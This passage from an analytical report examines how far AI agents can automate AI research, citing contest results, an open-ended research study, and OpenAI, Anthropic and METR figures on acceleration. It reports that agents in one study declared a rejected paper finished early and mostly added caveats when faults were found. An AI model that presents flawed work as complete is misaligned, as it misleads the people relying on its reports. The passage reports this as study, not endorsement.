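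METR (2026) warns that results from a closely related contest are hard to interpret because the agents' training data may already contain useful ideas from public code or published papers. But ideas from the contest can be useful outside it. One of its contributions was Muon, the optimiser discussed earlier, which developers have used in very large models such as GLM-4.5.

Agents can also handle a longer chain of work. In *Athanor* (2026), a team of four agents tried to turn a small open model that had only been through initial training into a useful assistant. After 104 hours and about $12,000 in chip time and model use, its average score on six tasks had risen from 15.9 to 67.3. The developer's own refined version scored 66.5. On a matching set of tasks held out from the agents, their model scored 48.2 and the developer's scored 47.9, so the gains carried over to tasks they hadn't seen.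 However, the agents combined known methods, and their target was a result that people had already reached.

Anthropic's project on weak supervisors was more open-ended. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The project cost roughly $18,000 in compute, and its result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

### Research that experts have to judge

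Most research has no automatic score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents perform without one, using the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An agent tried to answer each question and wrote its own paper, which the original authors reviewed. The agents couldn't look up the answers online, and the reviewers had already spent months on the same questions.

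Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, a $3,000 budget for running the model, and separate credits for chips. The agents read the literature, set up the computers and ran hundreds of experiments without help. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World, a trade publication. They found weak experimental designs, unsupported conclusions and prose so dense that they struggled to tell what the agents had done.

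The agents also made bad decisions about what to test. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the team, reports that the agents proposed some directions that impressed the experts, but quickly dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They trusted these easy, low-fidelity tests too much. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards.

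A lack of money doesn't explain these failures, since the agents spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000 budgets. One declared its paper finished seven hours early, shortly after its automated reviewer had rejected it again. The automated reviews had found many of the faults that the experts later pointed out, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. When the team repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, that agent spent the whole budget in just over two days and left about 100 hours unused.

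Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew a machine had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Members of the core team have also said publicly that recursive self-improvement is unlikely to be imminent. Better software around the model might have helped, and two thirds of the coauthors surveyed beforehand thought limits in this software might explain a failure. When the team asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the software using records from a pilot run, the model repeated some of the mistakes it was supposed to fix, such as giving too much weight to a single example.

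Newer models still fall short on some ordinary professional work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), a list of its publications, summarises a November test of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

Models' judgement does seem to be improving, though. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked various Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher could have done better, these figures don't show that Claude's judgement is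 better than the researchers' in general. With only 129 cases, the size of the improvement is also uncertain.

### What the companies measure

AI companies see far more research by agents than outsiders do, but they choose what to publish. RAND's *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found no systematic reporting of how much research AI does, how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's ideas. METR (2026) adds, in a note on measuring agents, that reports of AI's contributions are biased towards successes.

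OpenAI has since published some of this information in *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update that estimates how often its coding agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that part of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers give to agents.

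Success varied widely between kinds of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the update.

| Kind of work | Tasks agents completed alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
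| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve finished models | 25% |

Ease of checking doesn't fully explain these rates. A program can test much of the model-serving code for speed and correct output, yet agents completed only a quarter of that work on their own. They succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, although no program can fully judge whether an explanation is good. The complexity of the existing software may affect success as much as the difficulty of validation.

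An environment for evaluating models is a testing tool, so the 29% figure is especially relevant to whether agents can build better tests. Based on these figures, they still need help with most of that work.

People also supplied most of the important ideas. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the core ideas they named from the initial training of GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One said that the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. These accounts are anecdotal, but they address AI's contribution of ideas, which Sarma and colleagues found laboratories weren't reporting systematically.

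OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 30% of their team's compute and 40% of its people. If losing 30% of its compute cuts a team's output by at most 30%, the compute answer implies that the agents raise output by a factor of at most 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4. People may answer hypothetical questions carelessly, but the estimate is a useful contrast to the much larger gains staff report when asked how much faster they work.

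The amount of work agents do at OpenAI has grown much faster than the company's rate of progress. According to iXBT, agent use rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase that Infobae says began in May. On OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the company's leading models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The two figures cover different periods, and some of the benefit may appear later, when models still in development come out.

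The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). This suggests that testing capacity can grow, but the company had also made more compute available, so the increase can't be credited to agents alone.

At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that the increase still implies more than twice the output per researcher if new code is as good as old code. Some of his colleagues disagree, and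 the large study of software developers found that releases grew far less than coding activity.

Anthropic also reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. According to Infobae, Claude leads a task if it can do most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. None of the tasks that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

### Has progress at Anthropic doubled?

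Company staff produced nearly all of these figures. In November 2026, METR published an outside assessment after an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its work, though the companies give it access to their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the main result, METR's finding that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR measured this with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It said the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 because of other sources of error.

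METR thinks that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos avanzan al doble de velocidad* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate of AI's share as about 80%. If that share is right, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase over the old pace, and without AI the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

In informal polls, staff using the most capable internal model gave a much higher estimate of their own productivity gain, around twelvefold, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. The two figures could be compatible. If labour has a weight of one third, as in the earlier estimate of the loop's strength, a twelvefold gain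 in labour productivity raises research effort only 2.3-fold.

Outsiders can't check METR's case properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing the causes of the speedup would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was helping.

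The result also relies on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz, who thinks the acceleration is real and alarming, accepts that, judging by public models alone, Mythos could have been a single jump that left the underlying rate of progress unchanged.

Even a real doubling would not establish escape velocity, because progress might not keep accelerating without more compute. METR was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster, but it was still growing. Anthropic's spending on compute has increased about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI.

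METR's findings also include some evidence against a severe validation bottleneck. METR saw no sign that a shortage of data, algorithmic progress, training compute or compute for experiments would significantly hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view changed several times as it received more information. The capability index also covers tasks that are easy to verify, and METR says the index may exaggerate the real improvement. The same result could therefore come from a general acceleration or from one confined to easily checked work.

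### A shortage of tests or a missing skill

The speedruns may have succeeded and the papers been rejected because agents can easily test their ideas in a speedrun but not in open-ended research. If so, smarter models would still have to wait for slow, expensive tests. Alternatively, agents may have enough tests available but not know which ones to run or what to do with the results. In that case, better models could close much of the gap with the same resources.

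Waiting takes up most of some projects. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent spent about ten weeks developing neural-network designs. Roughly 90% of that time went on training models or queueing for chips, so by Amdahl's law an infinitely fast agent would have finished only 1.1 times as quickly. But the project used only about 2,400 chip-hours, an average of fewer than two chips at a time. More chips would have shortened the queue, and better choices might have reduced the number of runs.

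Current agents waste a lot of testing capacity. *ComputeWise* (2026) gave eight leading models research tasks and found that only 52% of their chip time went into work the answer needed. In one task, Claude Opus 5.5 took 19 hours to choose correctly among nine optimisers, keeping the chips busy 93% of the time. Yet eight of the nine could have been ruled out within their first half hour of training.

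If an agent eliminated all this waste, the same chips could do about 1.9 times as much useful work. The experiment used a simulated chip that replays the timing and results of recorded runs, so researchers can test a new agent without using real chips.

More computing power doesn't necessarily help an agent that uses it badly. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten agents each had a budget of 1,000 chip-hours to train a model, and people rated the results. Agents that used more chip-hours didn't tend to get higher ratings (the correlation was −0.21). Gemini 3.8 Flash used only 19 chip-hours, but people preferred its model to those of two agents that had each used about 1,000. With only ten agents, the correlation is very uncertain. The agents also chose how much of their budget to use, so some may have kept going because their early attempts had failed.

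These results, together with the unspent budgets in Kirgis and colleagues' study, suggest that poor judgement is the more immediate problem for today's agents, but they don't show what will limit better agents. An agent that stops hopeless runs early and chooses good experiments may still have to wait for the remaining tests to finish.

Models may also lack this skill because validation is scarce. They learn from feedback, and a company can't easily tell whether an agent made a good decision about a research programme that takes months. Reed's objection about practice data therefore applies to research itself. Anthropic is more optimistic and suggests "research taste" may be like explaining jokes, which models failed at for a while and then learned to do.

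A larger version of Kirgis and colleagues' experiment could help separate the two explanations. Researchers could collect several dozen unpublished papers and give their research questions to an older model and a newer one. They would randomly assign each agent either the usual resources or ten times as much chip time, with longer deadlines and access to full-scale test results. Experts would grade the agents' papers without knowing which model had written them or what resources it had.

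If a shortage of tests is the main limit, extra resources should help both models a lot, and the newer model should do only slightly better than the older one with the usual resources. If judgement is the main limit, the newer model should do clearly better with the usual resources, and the older one should waste most of any extra. Both effects could be large, and then the useful result would be their relative size.

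AI companies could get a similar answer from their own records by counting how many full-scale experiments they need for each improvement of a given size and checking whether that number falls as their models get better. To interpret the trend, they would also need to know which experiments AI had chosen, how much compute those experiments used and which improvements came from AI's ideas. Sarma and colleagues found that no frontier laboratory systematically reports this information.
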